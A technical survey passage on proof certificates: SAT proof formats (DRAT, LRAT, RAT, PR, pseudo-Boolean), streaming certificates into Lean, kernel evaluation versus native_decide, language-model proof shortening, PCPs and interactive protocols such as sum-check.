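Solvers learn many clauses that turn out to be unnecessary. drat-trim trims a proof by working backwards from the empty clause, marking the clauses that each check uses and skipping any that are unmarked. In a sample run shown on the web page *UNSAT proofs* (2022), it needed 156,638 of the 244,611 added clauses and 8,499 of the 32,270 original ones. Trimming an LRAT proof is simpler because the hints list the clauses that each step uses. Lrat-Trim, a tool by Pollitt and colleagues, does this.

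Trimming saves space and checking time, but it requires the complete proof. A checker that reads a certificate while the solver is still running cannot determine which clauses the final contradiction will depend on, so it has to check all of them.

Compression leaves the proof unchanged and adds only the time needed to compress and decompress it. Heule, Kullmann and Marek reduced their 200 TB proof to 14 TB by applying special methods for clauses and then general-purpose tools. That was still too large to share, so they published the cubes instead. The cubes form a tree, so storing a single literal for each one was enough, and all of them fit into 68 GB.

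The cube files are about 3,000 times smaller than the DRAT proofs because they leave out the refutations. Checking the result therefore requires running the solver on the cubes again, which takes about 13,000 CPU hours, and then checking its output, which takes 16,000 hours. Heule, Kullmann and Marek thought this would still be less burdensome than downloading and decompressing many terabytes.

The files also have to remain available. Szeider reports that in August 2026 the project's web page still worked, but the link to the 68 GB archive did not. Without another copy, a reader would also have to repeat the splitting, which took longer than the solving.

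Some projects do not store the certificates. Heule and Scheucher used a SAT solver to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of an empty convex hexagon. When Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues formalized the result, they ran the solver again and passed each certificate directly to cake_lpr. This check was as thorough as one on stored files, but other people cannot repeat it without repeating the solving. Until they do, they have to trust the team's report that cake_lpr accepted every certificate.

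### Steps that do more than propagate

A RUP step adds only clauses that follow from the formula, and we can expand it into at most as many resolution steps as it has hints. Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas must be exponentially long, so RUP certificates for these formulas must be too. Szeider's certificate for ten pigeons and nine holes, which CaDiCaL produced using only RUP steps, is 63 MB.

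DRAT and LRAT also allow RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology) steps, which may add a clause that does not follow from the others, as long as it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. One literal of the new clause is the pivot. For each current clause containing the pivot's negation, the checker removes that negation, joins the remaining literals to the new clause, and confirms by RUP that the result follows.

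To see why this is safe, suppose an assignment satisfies all current clauses but not the new one. Changing the pivot to true satisfies the new clause, and only clauses containing the pivot's negation could become false. The check showed that if we remove the negated pivot from any such clause and join the rest to the new clause, the result was true before the change. All literals of the new clause were false then, so the other clause must contain another true literal, which keeps it true after the change.

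RAT steps can introduce extension variables. Suppose y is a new variable that stands for "a and b". Its definition has three clauses:

- "not y or a" and "not y or b" pass with "not y" as the pivot, because no current clause contains y.
- "y or not a or not b" passes with y as the pivot. Joining it to the rest of "not y or a" gives a clause that contains both a and "not a", so it is always true. The same happens with b.

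Cook's short refutation of the pigeonhole formulas can therefore serve as a certificate. The version that Grosof and colleagues analyzed adds 2,505 clauses for nine holes.

RAT steps also justify symmetry breaking. The five colors in the Schur problem are interchangeable, so every coloring has up to 120 versions that differ only in the names of the colors. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that rule out most of these versions, and RAT steps show that these clauses cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Without symmetry breaking, the two-petabyte certificate would have been about 120 times as large.

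RAT steps are harder to check because each one depends on every clause that contains the pivot's negation, and missing one of these clauses could lead the checker to accept an invalid step. LRAT therefore requires a RAT step's line to list all of them, with hints for each, and the checker has to confirm that none is missing. In an example from Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, one RAT step replaces three RUP steps, but its line has to list three such clauses with two hints each. RAT steps also limit parallel checking. Philipp's checker can verify the lines of a RUP-only certificate independently, but it checks them in order if it finds a RAT step.

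Propagation redundancy (PR) generalizes RAT by letting a step change many variables at once instead of only the pivot. Each PR line includes a witness, which is an assignment that makes the new clause true. The checker assumes that the new clause is false and confirms by propagation that every current clause would still hold after the changes in the witness. Any solution of the current clauses that violates the new one can therefore be repaired by applying the witness.

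For the pigeonhole formula with n holes, suppose pigeon i sits in hole n and pigeon n + 1 sits in hole j. If they swap places, every clause that held before still holds. We can therefore add the clause "not x(i, n) or not x(n + 1, j)", with the swap as the witness. After we do this for every j below n, a RUP step shows that pigeon i is not in hole n, since otherwise pigeon n + 1 would have no hole. Repeating this for every i up to n leaves n pigeons and n − 1 holes. For nine holes, the refutation takes 285 clauses and no new variables.

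The file must store a witness for each PR step, and the checker must examine every clause the witness affects. LPR, a version with hints, extends LRAT, so an LRAT checker needs only modest additions to support it. The checker cake_lpr accepts LPR.

VeriPB replaces clauses with pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. The clause "not x or not y" becomes x + y ≤ 1. The checker can add inequalities, multiply them by whole numbers, and divide them and round the result. For example, adding x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1 gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, x + y + z ≤ 1.

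Adding one pigeon at a time in the same way gives an inequality that allows at most one of the ten pigeons in a given hole. This takes eight divisions per hole, or 72 for nine holes. The sum of the nine inequalities allows at most nine placements, while the pigeon clauses require at least ten.

VeriPB also has witness rules that cover symmetry breaking. Bart Bogaerts and colleagues added a rule for cases where one repair may not be enough. The proof fixes an order on assignments and shows that each repair leads to a smaller assignment. There are finitely many assignments, so the repairs must eventually stop at a solution that satisfies the new constraint. A checker for these proofs needs exact integer arithmetic, propagation that accounts for coefficients, and code for the order. Szeider notes that VeriPB proofs already have a verified checker, CakePB.

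| Steps | Refutation for ten pigeons and nine holes | Additional work for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| RUP only | 63 MB from CaDiCaL | none |
| RAT | 2,505 clauses | examine every clause with the negated pivot |
| PR | 285 clauses | examine every clause that the witness affects |
| Pseudo-Boolean | 72 divisions and a final sum | integer arithmetic and rounding |

The rows use different units, so they do not give a precise ranking. People also designed the three short refutations for this particular formula.

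### Streaming certificates into Lean

A standalone checker such as cake_lpr prints a verdict when it accepts a certificate, but a proof assistant can use that verdict as a lemma only if someone adds it as an axiom. Szeider's tool lrat-catcher instead turns an LRAT certificate into a Lean theorem while the solver is still running, without saving the certificate to disk.

Lean's library includes an LRAT checker and a proof that any formula it refutes is unsatisfiable. The solver writes its certificate to a pipe, and the Lean process reads it in blocks, keeping only the current set of clauses after each one. When the checker reaches the empty clause, Lean records the theorem that the original formula is unsatisfiable. The soundness proof covers every possible stream, so a damaged or malicious certificate can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Szeider tested this by cutting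 one certificate short, inserting garbage into another, and stopping the solver partway through a third, and Lean rejected all three.

Lean runs the checker as compiled code and adds an axiom that records the result. The theorem therefore depends on Lean's compiler and on 171 lines of code that read the pipe. An older Lean command, `lrat_proof`, avoids these dependencies by turning every line of the certificate into part of a proof for the kernel to check. `lrat_proof` ran out of memory on the 63 MB pigeonhole certificate, which lrat-catcher processed in about 3 seconds of CPU time.

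Checkers that produce a theorem take longer than those that only report a verdict. On a 276 MB certificate, lrat-catcher used about 15 times as much CPU time as lrat_isa, the fastest verified checker in the comparison. On the 58.7 GB certificate, it took 54 minutes when reading from a file, compared with 43 for cake_lpr. When Lean checked that certificate while CaDiCaL was producing it, solving and checking together took 347 minutes, 18% longer than solving alone. Lammich, who wrote lrat_isa, had already streamed certificates from CaDiCaL into it with very little overhead, so streaming itself need not add much time.

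Memory also limits checking. The checker stores clauses in an array by number, and deleted clauses leave gaps. On a 491 GB certificate, at most 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at once, but the array grew until the process needed 23 GB. Removing the gaps at regular intervals reduced this to 3.7 GB but increased CPU time by 45%. The later lines of the certificate then need new clause numbers, which a separate program supplies. Nobody has to trust that program, because a wrong number can only make the check fail.

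Szeider also used the tool to prove five mathematical results, with the encoding into clauses written and verified in Lean. The Pythagorean and Schur projects had used unverified C programs for this step.

| Result | Solving (CPU hours) | Certificates | Import into Lean (CPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey number R(4, 4) = 18 | 6.5 | 85.5 GB | 3.3 |
| Queen placements on a 19 × 19 board | 34 | 566 GB | 22 |
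| No clique of size 128 in the Keller graph G₇,₃ | 51 | 773 GB | 199 |
| Van der Waerden number w(2; 3, 17) = 279 | 224 | 2.78 TB | 111 |
| Van der Waerden number w(2; 3, 18) = 312 | 4,045 | 25.9 TB | 1,087 |

The import took less time than solving in every case except the Keller graph, where 180 of the 199 hours went to a series of certificates that justify symmetry breaking and use RAT steps. For the van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced numbers of the same color, Szeider kept none of the refutations. The larger of the two required 909,558 cubes. Of these, 19 exceeded the 24-hour limit, so he split each into 256 smaller ones.

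The largest test was the empty hexagon problem. Szeider solved it again and streamed 174 TB of certificates for 312,418 cubes into Lean, and all of them passed. On a sample of the cubes, checking took about a quarter as much CPU time as solving, and he estimates about 21% for the full run. He does not claim the combined theorem, because the run used an earlier version of the tool that gave the input stream the same name in every import, so the axioms from different cubes contradict one another. The current version gives each import its own name, but nobody stored the certificates, so applying the correction would mean solving the whole problem again.

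## Proof assistants: work done by the proof and work done by the kernel

When importing a SAT certificate into Lean, users can have the kernel check every step or accept a compiled checker's answer as an axiom. The same choice arises in any other Lean proof that contains a long calculation.

### From source text to proof term

Here is a Lean proof that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
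  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem, and the other two are tactics, commands that build parts of a proof. `intro h` assumes "p and q" and names this assumption h, leaving only "q and p" to prove. `exact` proves it with a pair made of the second half of h followed by the first.

The kernel never sees these tactics. As the Lean Language Reference's *Terms* explains, a component called the elaborator translates what people write into a minimal core language, and the kernel checks the result. In that language, the proof is a function:

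```
fun (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

In Lean, a proof term for "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For p → p, which took five lines to prove in Hirsch's Hilbert-style system, the proof term is `fun h => h`.

The kernel computes what each part of the term proves. Since h proves "p and q", `And.right p q h` proves q and `And.left p q h` proves p. `And.intro q p` combines a proof of q and a proof of p, in that order, into a proof of "q and p". This result matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term.

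The tactic proof has nine tokens, counting `by` and each punctuation mark. If we draw the statement and the proof term as trees in the core language, the statement has 15 nodes and the proof term has 31. The term is larger because the elaborator fills in details that the source omits. For example, `h.2` becomes `And.right p q h`, which has four names and three function applications.

The size of a proof term relative to the search time and source length behind it varies a great deal from proof to proof. A tactic may search for a long time and find a small term, or produce a huge one from a single word of source. A term can also be small because it refers by name to a library theorem, which the kernel checked earlier and does not check again.

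*Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that nobody has to trust the tactics, however complicated they are, because the kernel checks the term. But checking a Lean file from source means running the tactics, elaborating the result and then checking the term. Only someone who already has the term can skip the first two steps.

### Systems that keep no proof

Lean stores its proof terms on disk, but proof assistants in the LCF tradition, such as HOL Light and Isabelle, normally do not. LCF stands for "logic for computable functions", which Robin Milner implemented at Stanford in the early 1970s. His first system stored every step, and long proofs filled the computer's memory. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, he made "theorem" a data type whose values only a few trusted functions can create.

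Each rule of the logic has one such function. The function for modus ponens takes the theorems "P implies Q" and P, checks that the second matches the premise of the first, and returns the theorem Q. Other code can call these functions in any order, but the programming language prevents it from creating a theorem in any other way. The system therefore checks each step as it happens and can then discard it. Checking a proof with a billion steps needs only enough memory for the theorems still in use, much like checking a SAT certificate that is read from a pipe.

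The disadvantage of LCF-style systems is that they leave no proof for anyone else to check unless they also log their steps, which some can do. Without a log, repeating the check means running the whole script again, including every search its tactics perform. Lean stores proof terms, so the tool lean4checker can pass them through the kernel again, and other tools can export them to kernels written by other people.

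### Checking by computation

Lean's kernel also evaluates expressions, and it treats two expressions as equal if they compute to the same value. Lean defines the natural numbers from 0 and a successor function s, with two equations for addition:

- n + 0 = n
- n + s(m) = s(n + m)

The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can be just `rfl`, which stands for the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel then has to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same. It can do this by using the second equation twice and the first once, which turns 2 + 2 into s(s(2)), or 4.

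The same one-word proof works for 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 2,000,000, but applying the equations takes a million and one steps. Lean's kernel avoids them by using a fast arithmetic library for natural numbers. The kernel has no such shortcut for functions that users define.

Suppose we define a function that tests whether n is prime by dividing it by every number from 2 up to its square root. This takes 30 divisions for 1009 and about 1.5 billion for 2⁶¹ − 1, a 19-digit prime. The proof has one line in both cases because the kernel does the divisions when it evaluates the function. Each additional digit in n multiplies the number of divisions by about three.

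A longer proof can take much less computation to check. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. For a prime p, it consists of a number a and the prime factors of p − 1, with a similar certificate for each factor. The checker confirms that a^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and that a^((p − 1)/q) does not for each prime factor q of p − 1. Both conditions can hold only if p is prime.

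For 1009, we can take a = 11 and the factors 2, 3 and 7, since 1008 = 2⁴ × 3² × 7. The certificate for 2⁶¹ − 1 lists the 12 prime factors of 2⁶¹ − 2, the largest being 1,321. These are small enough to test for primality directly. The checker also computes 13 powers, which takes at most about 1,600 multiplications if it squares repeatedly. With these few extra lines of data, it avoids more than a billion divisions.

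### Proof by reflection

We can use evaluation to replace logical steps on a large scale. This technique, called proof by reflection, has three parts:

1. Write a function in the proof assistant's own language that takes a problem and returns true or false.
2. Prove once that whenever the function returns true, the statement in question holds.
3. For each particular problem, apply this theorem and let the kernel run the function.

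The best-known example is the four-color theorem, which states that any map in the plane can be colored with four colors so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976. A later version of the proof, by Neil Robertson and three colleagues, uses a list of 633 arrangements of regions. A smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, but none of them can occur in it, so no counterexample exists.

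To rule out an arrangement, a program examines the ways to color the ring of regions around it. Roughly speaking, it tries to extend each coloring to the inside, first exchanging two colors in part of the map if necessary. The largest rings have 14 regions and 199,291 colorings, even if we count colorings that differ only in the names of the colors as one.

Writing out a logical derivation for every coloring of every ring would produce an enormous proof. Georges Gonthier, who completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Coq in 2005, instead wrote the test as a Coq function and proved it correct. The kernel then ran this function on the arrangements. The proof is far shorter than a list of all the cases, but the kernel still has to work through them.

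The length of a proof by evaluation does not limit the time needed to check it. Boolos's function f is easy to define in Lean, and "f(4, 4) is even" then has a one-line proof by evaluation. To check it, the kernel would have to compute a tower of 65,536 2s, which no computer can do. A few lines of induction prove that every value of f is even, and the kernel can check those at once.

Lean's proofs by evaluation therefore do not form a proof system in Cook and Reckhow's sense, which requires checking in polynomial time. Counting every evaluation step as part of the proof would restore polynomial-time checking, but the one-line proofs would then be as long as the computations they replace.

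### Three settings for a large computation

*Proofs by computation* (Mitra, 2025) lists three options for computation-heavy proofs in Lean and criticizes all three. The kernel can run the computation, compiled code can run it, or a custom program can write out an explicit proof.

| Setting | What the proof term contains | What we must trust besides the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steps | every step of the calculation | nothing |
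| Kernel evaluation (`decide`) | the function and the claim that it returns true | nothing |
| Compiled code (`native_decide`) | an axiom that records the result | the compiler and any code that replaces Lean definitions |

Explicit steps take the most space, and each kind of problem needs its own program to produce them. Kernel evaluation needs only the command `decide`, which applies to any statement for which Lean has a decision procedure. By default, Lean evaluates the procedure twice, once during elaboration and once in the kernel. The variant `decide +kernel` skips the first evaluation. Both versions can get stuck on recursive functions that Lean accepts because of a separate termination proof, since evaluating the function may require evaluating that proof.

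Kernel evaluation is often fast enough. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies a just-in-time compiler down to its machine code in about 485,000 lines of Lean. It uses `decide +kernel` to confirm that the program file matches the version in the proof, which takes about 80 seconds.

Running checks in the kernel can require a very large computer. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) has a switch for running the same finite checks either in the kernel or as compiled code. In kernel mode, the largest files can take hours and hundreds of gigabytes of memory on a server with 512 GB. Compiled code is practical for everyday development, and the kernel can repeat the checks for the final version.

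Compiled code is faster because it runs directly on the processor, whereas the kernel rewrites expressions step by step. Using it means trusting that the compiled program gives the same answer as the Lean definition. Lean also lets programmers attach a faster replacement to a definition, and native evaluation uses the replacement, so users must trust more than the compiler. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) therefore objected that users were trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". If a replacement gives a different answer from the definition, `native_decide` can prove a false statement.

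Lean 4.29, whose first release candidate appeared in February 2026, changed how the `native_decide` tactic works. Previously, the proof term contained a general axiom about compiled code, and the kernel called the compiler during checking. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that the tactic would instead run the computation itself and, if the answer is true, add an axiom stating that result, so each computation now has its own axiom. The older mechanism still exists, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes it as deprecated.

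The command `#print axioms` shows these axioms along with everything else a theorem assumes. Under the old system, the list showed only that the proof relied on the compiler somewhere. Now it names each computed result, and clicking a name leads to the tactic that added it. External checkers could not check the old proofs because they had no access to Lean's compiler. They should be able to read the new ones, but they have to accept each computed result without checking it.

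Mitra asked for a tactic between `decide` and `native_decide`, one that would run compiled code but also construct a proof of the result. Lean 4.29 added a tactic, `cbv`, that comes close to this. It evaluates an expression by rewriting, can use theorems that users register for this purpose, and needs no axiom about compiled code. The release notes for *Lean 4.29.0-rc1* (2026) describe an early form as experimental and unsuitable for production use. Lean 4.30.0 (2026), released in May, expanded it considerably.

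### Programs that shorten proofs

Language models often write Lean proofs that are correct but much longer than necessary. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model trained to shorten them. A simple program first removes tactics that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the process starts again from the shortest valid proof. Since Lean checks the proofs and a program counts their tokens, no human has to judge the results.

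On 194 proofs from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, the average length fell from 334 tokens to 75, and the average reduction per proof was 87.9%. On 75 longer proofs from PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition, the average length fell from 1,468 tokens to 811, and the average reduction per proof was 57.2%. For four proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average reduction per proof was about half.

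Most of the shorter proofs also ran faster. Of the miniF2F proofs, 114 sped up by more than 10%, and 56 of those by more than 50%. For PutnamBench, the figures were 50 and 22. These times include tactics, elaboration and kernel checking but exclude library loading, so they do not show how much of the time was saved in the kernel.

One of the faster proofs shows that if x is a negative integer and 24x leaves remainder 15 when divided by 1199, then x is at most −449. The original proof tried all 448 negative integers greater than −449 and took 2.5 seconds. The new one calls a tactic for integer arithmetic once and takes half a second.

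In another example, removing hints made the proof faster. The original proof gives 18 possibly useful facts as hints to a tactic for inequalities, and the shorter version gives six. The tactic multiplies facts in pairs. If a fact can also pair with itself, 18 facts form 171 pairs and six form 21. The running time fell from 5.6 seconds to 1.2. Unlike LRAT hints, these only guide the search, so unnecessary ones add work.

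Some shorter proofs were far slower. In one problem, the positive integers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, and the goal is to prove that m + n is at least 72. Both proofs assume that the sum is smaller, so m and n are at most 71, and then try the possible values of m. The original uses a quick arithmetic test to eliminate 69 of the 71 values, and tries every n only for the remaining two. ProofOptimizer removed that test, so the shorter proof tries all 71 × 71 = 5,041 pairs and takes 74.6 seconds to run instead of 4.9.

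This fact has a short proof that is also quick to check. We can write m = 8a and n = 8b, where a and b have no common factor. Since mn = 8 × 112, ab = 14, so a and b are 1 and 14 or 2 and 7 in some order. Their sum is at least 9, so m + n is at least 72. The model's proof has fewer tokens than the original, but it replaces reasoning with brute force.

In the other slow example, each term of a sequence is one more than the last. The original proof derives a formula for the terms and uses it to add them up. The shorter proof expands a sum of 98 terms and proves the rest with a general tactic for linear arithmetic, which increases the time from 0.9 to 10.8 seconds.

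Gu and colleagues also ran the same method to minimize heartbeats instead of tokens. Heartbeats are a repeatable measure of how much work Lean does. The slow miniF2F proofs disappeared, and 81 proofs rather than 56 sped up by more than 50%. The average length still fell to 96 tokens, so most of the shortening did not require extra work from Lean.

### Length and speed as separate goals

In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) retested ProofOptimizer's published miniF2F proofs. The shortened proofs were about one second faster on average, but the average relative change was a 13% slowdown because a few short proofs became many times slower. For example, if one proof goes from 1 second to 10 and another from 20 seconds to 5, the total falls from 21 seconds to 15, but the average percentage change is an increase of more than 400%.

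Their own system combines an existing language model with 9,237 refactoring strategies, each labeled with its usual effect on compile time. When the system ignored these labels, it shortened miniF2F proofs by 88% but doubled the average relative compile time. When it preferred strategies that save time, the average fell by 30%. On PutnamBench, the system reduced compile time by 37% even without the labels, and by 43% with them.

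In *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026) jointly optimize proofs for length, heartbeats and compatibility with several Lean versions. The score is the average of three percentages: the reduction in tokens, the reduction in heartbeats, and the share of required versions that accept the proof. They tell the model that a longer proof can score better if it reduces heartbeats enough. On 60 problems, their system reached a mean score of 82.18 after a search that took two days on four graphics processors. Since every final proof passed on every required version, the reductions in length and heartbeats must average about 73%.

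Other tools make smaller changes. *AXLE* (2026) deletes unused steps with fixed rules and undoes any round of changes that causes an error. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) extracts parts of generated proofs as separate theorems, which later proofs can use by name.

Savings on single proofs do not always carry over to a whole library. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes an archive of 3.2 million lines of Lean that AI agents maintain and regularly shorten. Each row compares one complete build before a change with one after it:

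| Change | Lines removed | Build time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler proof searches | 511 | 5.30 → 5.25 |
| Compression of the whole library | 45,217 | 16.11 → 15.59 |
| Shorter proofs from contributors | 12,515 | 21.83 → 23.01 |
| Simpler certificates | 513 | 30.22 → 29.13 |
| Changes to reduce elaboration work | 54,965 | 28.46 → 26.82 |

The build was about 5% slower after 12,515 lines were removed and almost 4% faster after 513 were removed. There was only one run before and after each change, so differences this small could be chance. Ilin also states that AI wrote almost all of the paper. The difference was larger for one project in the archive, which grew by 31 lines while its compile time fell from 118 seconds to 94.

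## Checking a proof without reading all of it

Every checker described so far reads the whole proof, so its running time is at least proportional to the proof's length. A checker can avoid this if the prover first rewrites the proof in a longer form, in which any mistake shows up almost everywhere. The checker then reads a few random places, with a small risk of missing an error.

Sampling doesn't work on an ordinary proof, because if one line in a billion is wrong, a checker that reads 100 random lines has a one in ten million chance of finding it. The longer form uses polynomials so that a single mistake changes many places. Take the sequences 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, and treat each as the values of a polynomial of degree at most 2 at the points 0, 1 and 2. The first polynomial is 0 and the second is x(x − 1)/2. The original sequences differ in one place, but the lists of the polynomials' values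 at all 101 points modulo the prime 101 differ in 99. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points.

Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy applied this idea to formal proofs in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991). For any ε > 0, a program can turn a proof of length N into a "transparent" proof in time N^(1+ε). A checker can then verify the transparent proof in time polynomial in log N, with a larger exponent for smaller ε. The checker doesn't have time to read a long theorem in full, so the theorem must also be written in an error-correcting code, which makes the encoded versions of any two different theorems differ in many places.

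### Length, places read and error

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem followed soon afterwards and reduced the number of places to a constant. In the form that Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024) give in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, a polynomial-time procedure turns a CNF with three literals per clause into a list of constraints, each on two symbols from a fixed alphabet. If the CNF is satisfiable, some choice of symbols meets every constraint. If it is unsatisfiable, every choice violates at least a fixed share of the constraints. The symbols are the proof, and the checker picks a random constraint and reads its two symbols.

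This also covers formal proofs, because we can translate the question of whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols into a CNF formula, and any such proof gives a satisfying assignment.

The original theorem made proofs polynomially longer, and the checker might catch only a tiny share of false claims. According to Bafna and colleagues, Irit Dinur reduced the length to n times a power of log n in 2007, but her method cannot bring the chance of accepting a false claim below one half. In 2008, Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz made that chance as small as desired, with proofs longer by a factor of about 2^√(log n). The 2024 construction combines both advantages, since for any δ > 0 its proofs have length at most n(log n)^C and its checker accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, where C depends on δ. The proofs can still be enormous. If n is a billion, log₂ n is about 30, so with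 C = 5 the proof could be about 24 million times as long.

Repeating the check reduces the error without lengthening the proof. If one check misses a false claim half the time, 40 independent checks all miss it with probability below 10⁻¹², and they read 80 symbols in total. Parallel repetition instead combines t checks into one that still reads two symbols, but the symbols are larger and the proof's length is raised to the power t.

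### Questions instead of a certificate

A transparent proof has to start from an ordinary one, so if a formula has only exponentially long proofs, the prover must still write one down. An interactive protocol can avoid the written proof by having the verifier send the prover random questions and check whether the answers are consistent. An honest prover always passes, but if the claim is false, every prover fails with high probability, however much computing power it has.

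In the early 1990s, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the sum-check protocol, and Adi Shamir used similar methods to prove that IP = PSPACE. This means the problems that have an interactive protocol with a polynomial-time verifier are exactly those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Unsatisfiability is one of them, so it has such a protocol whether or not NP = coNP.

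To see how sum-check works, take again the clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y). The clause "x or y" is false exactly when (1 − x)(1 − y) is 1, so we represent it by 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Doing the same for the other clauses and multiplying gives

P(x, y) = [1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)] × [1 − (1 − x)y] × [1 − x(1 − y)] × [1 − xy].

When x and y are each 0 or 1, P is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise. The sum of P over the four assignments is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, which the prover claims is 0.

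1. The prover sends g(x) = P(x, 0) + P(x, 1), which simplifies to 2x − 2x². The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 0, picks a random value for x, say 3, and computes g(3) = −12. The prover must now show that P(3, 0) + P(3, 1) = −12.
2. The prover sends h(y) = P(3, y) = 36y⁴ − 72y³ + 17y² + 19y − 6. The verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = −6 − 6 = −12, picks a random value for y, say 2, and computes h(2) = 100.

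The verifier then computes P(3, 2) directly from the clauses. The four factors are −1, 5, 4 and −5, and their product is 100, so the verifier accepts. In practice, all arithmetic is modulo a large prime such as 2⁶¹ − 1, and the random values come from the whole range.

Suppose we drop the last clause, so that x = y = 1 satisfies the formula, but the prover still claims that the sum is 0. The correct first polynomial is now 2x − x². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. If it sends 2x − 2x² as before, the two polynomials agree only at x = 0. At x = 3 the prover has to defend the value −12, while the correct value is −3, so it has to send a wrong polynomial in the second round too.

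With three clauses, the polynomials have degree at most 3, so a wrong polynomial agrees with the correct one at no more than three points. A cheating prover succeeds only if one of the verifier's two random values is such a point. Modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. With n variables and m clauses, the protocol has n rounds, and the error probability is at most nm divided by the prime.

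### What the prover has to compute

The prover's first message is short, but to compute it the prover has to sum over half the truth table. With 30 variables, that is 537 million assignments for each of several values of x.

Haken's theorem and other resolution lower bounds do not apply to this prover, because they limit how short a list of clauses can be, and the prover never derives a clause. The exchange is also not a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would choose x = 0, it could send 2x − 2x² for the satisfiable formula and answer honestly afterward, and the verifier would accept. A record of the exchange therefore convinces only someone who trusts that the questions were random.

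Even without the resolution bounds, the prover's task is hard. For 100 holes, the truth table of the pigeonhole formula has 2^10,100 rows. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) notes that if the prover could always finish in polynomial time, every NP problem would have a fast randomized algorithm, which most researchers think is impossible.

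### Provers that reuse a solver's work

In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues argue that interactive protocols remained unused because their provers use none of the techniques that let solvers avoid building truth tables. They designed a protocol for a solver based on binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are truth tables drawn as branching diagrams with identical parts merged. Merging can make the diagram far smaller than the table.

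Their protocol keeps the polynomials small by replacing x² with x, which changes nothing when x is 0 or 1, and the verifier checks each replacement. The polynomials the prover needs then correspond to the BDDs the solver builds and to intermediate stages of building them. The prover can evaluate each polynomial at the verifier's random values in time proportional to the size of the corresponding diagram.

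They tested their tool, blic, on 172 quantified formulas, in which "for all" and "there exists" apply to variables that are true or false. With a limit of ten minutes, it solved 96, while three existing solvers solved 98, 91 and 87. The prover's part of the protocol took about 2.8 times as long as computing the BDDs. On formulas about a domino game, they compared blic with PGBDDQ, another BDD-based solver that writes ordinary certificates:

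| Size of game | Solving and certifying, blic / PGBDDQ | Data sent or stored, blic / PGBDDQ | Checking, blic / PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s / 3.7 s | 1.2 / 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s / 3.8 s |
| 20 | 0.53 s / 83 s | 11.6 / 199 MiB | 0.06 s / 79 s |
| 40 | 25 s / 4,827 s | 133 / 7,468 MiB | 0.99 s / 5,464 s |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and use a text format, so part of the difference comes from the implementation. The chance that blic's verifier accepts a wrong answer here is below one in a billion. Blic's advantage disappears on formulas with many variables but very small BDDs, because the verifier's work depends on the formula and doesn't shrink when the formula is easy to solve.

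Modern SAT solvers do not use BDDs, so the next step was a protocol for resolution. Czerner and colleagues built one for the Davis–Putnam procedure from the 1960s, which removes a variable x by resolving every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x". The usual polynomials do not contain enough information to follow this step, so the protocol represents "x" by 1 − x, "not x" by x³, "or" by multiplication and "and" by addition. An assignment satisfies the formula if the result is 0.

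For the same four clauses, the polynomial is S − Sx + Sx³, where S = 1 − y + y³. To remove x from a₃x³ + a₁x + a₀, the verifier computes a₀ + a₁ − a₁a₃, which here gives S². Resolving on x produces four clauses, and S² is their polynomial. The verifier can therefore follow the step with a few multiplications, however many clauses the prover handles. The verifier's program has about 100 lines. But Davis–Putnam is several orders of magnitude slower than modern solvers, so the protocol has no practical use yet.

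*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) presents ResCertify, a protocol that works for any resolution refutation. It encodes the refutation as three polynomials. One gives the clause on each line, and the other two give the line numbers of its premises. The verifier's time is proportional to the length of the formula plus the logarithm of the length of the refutation.

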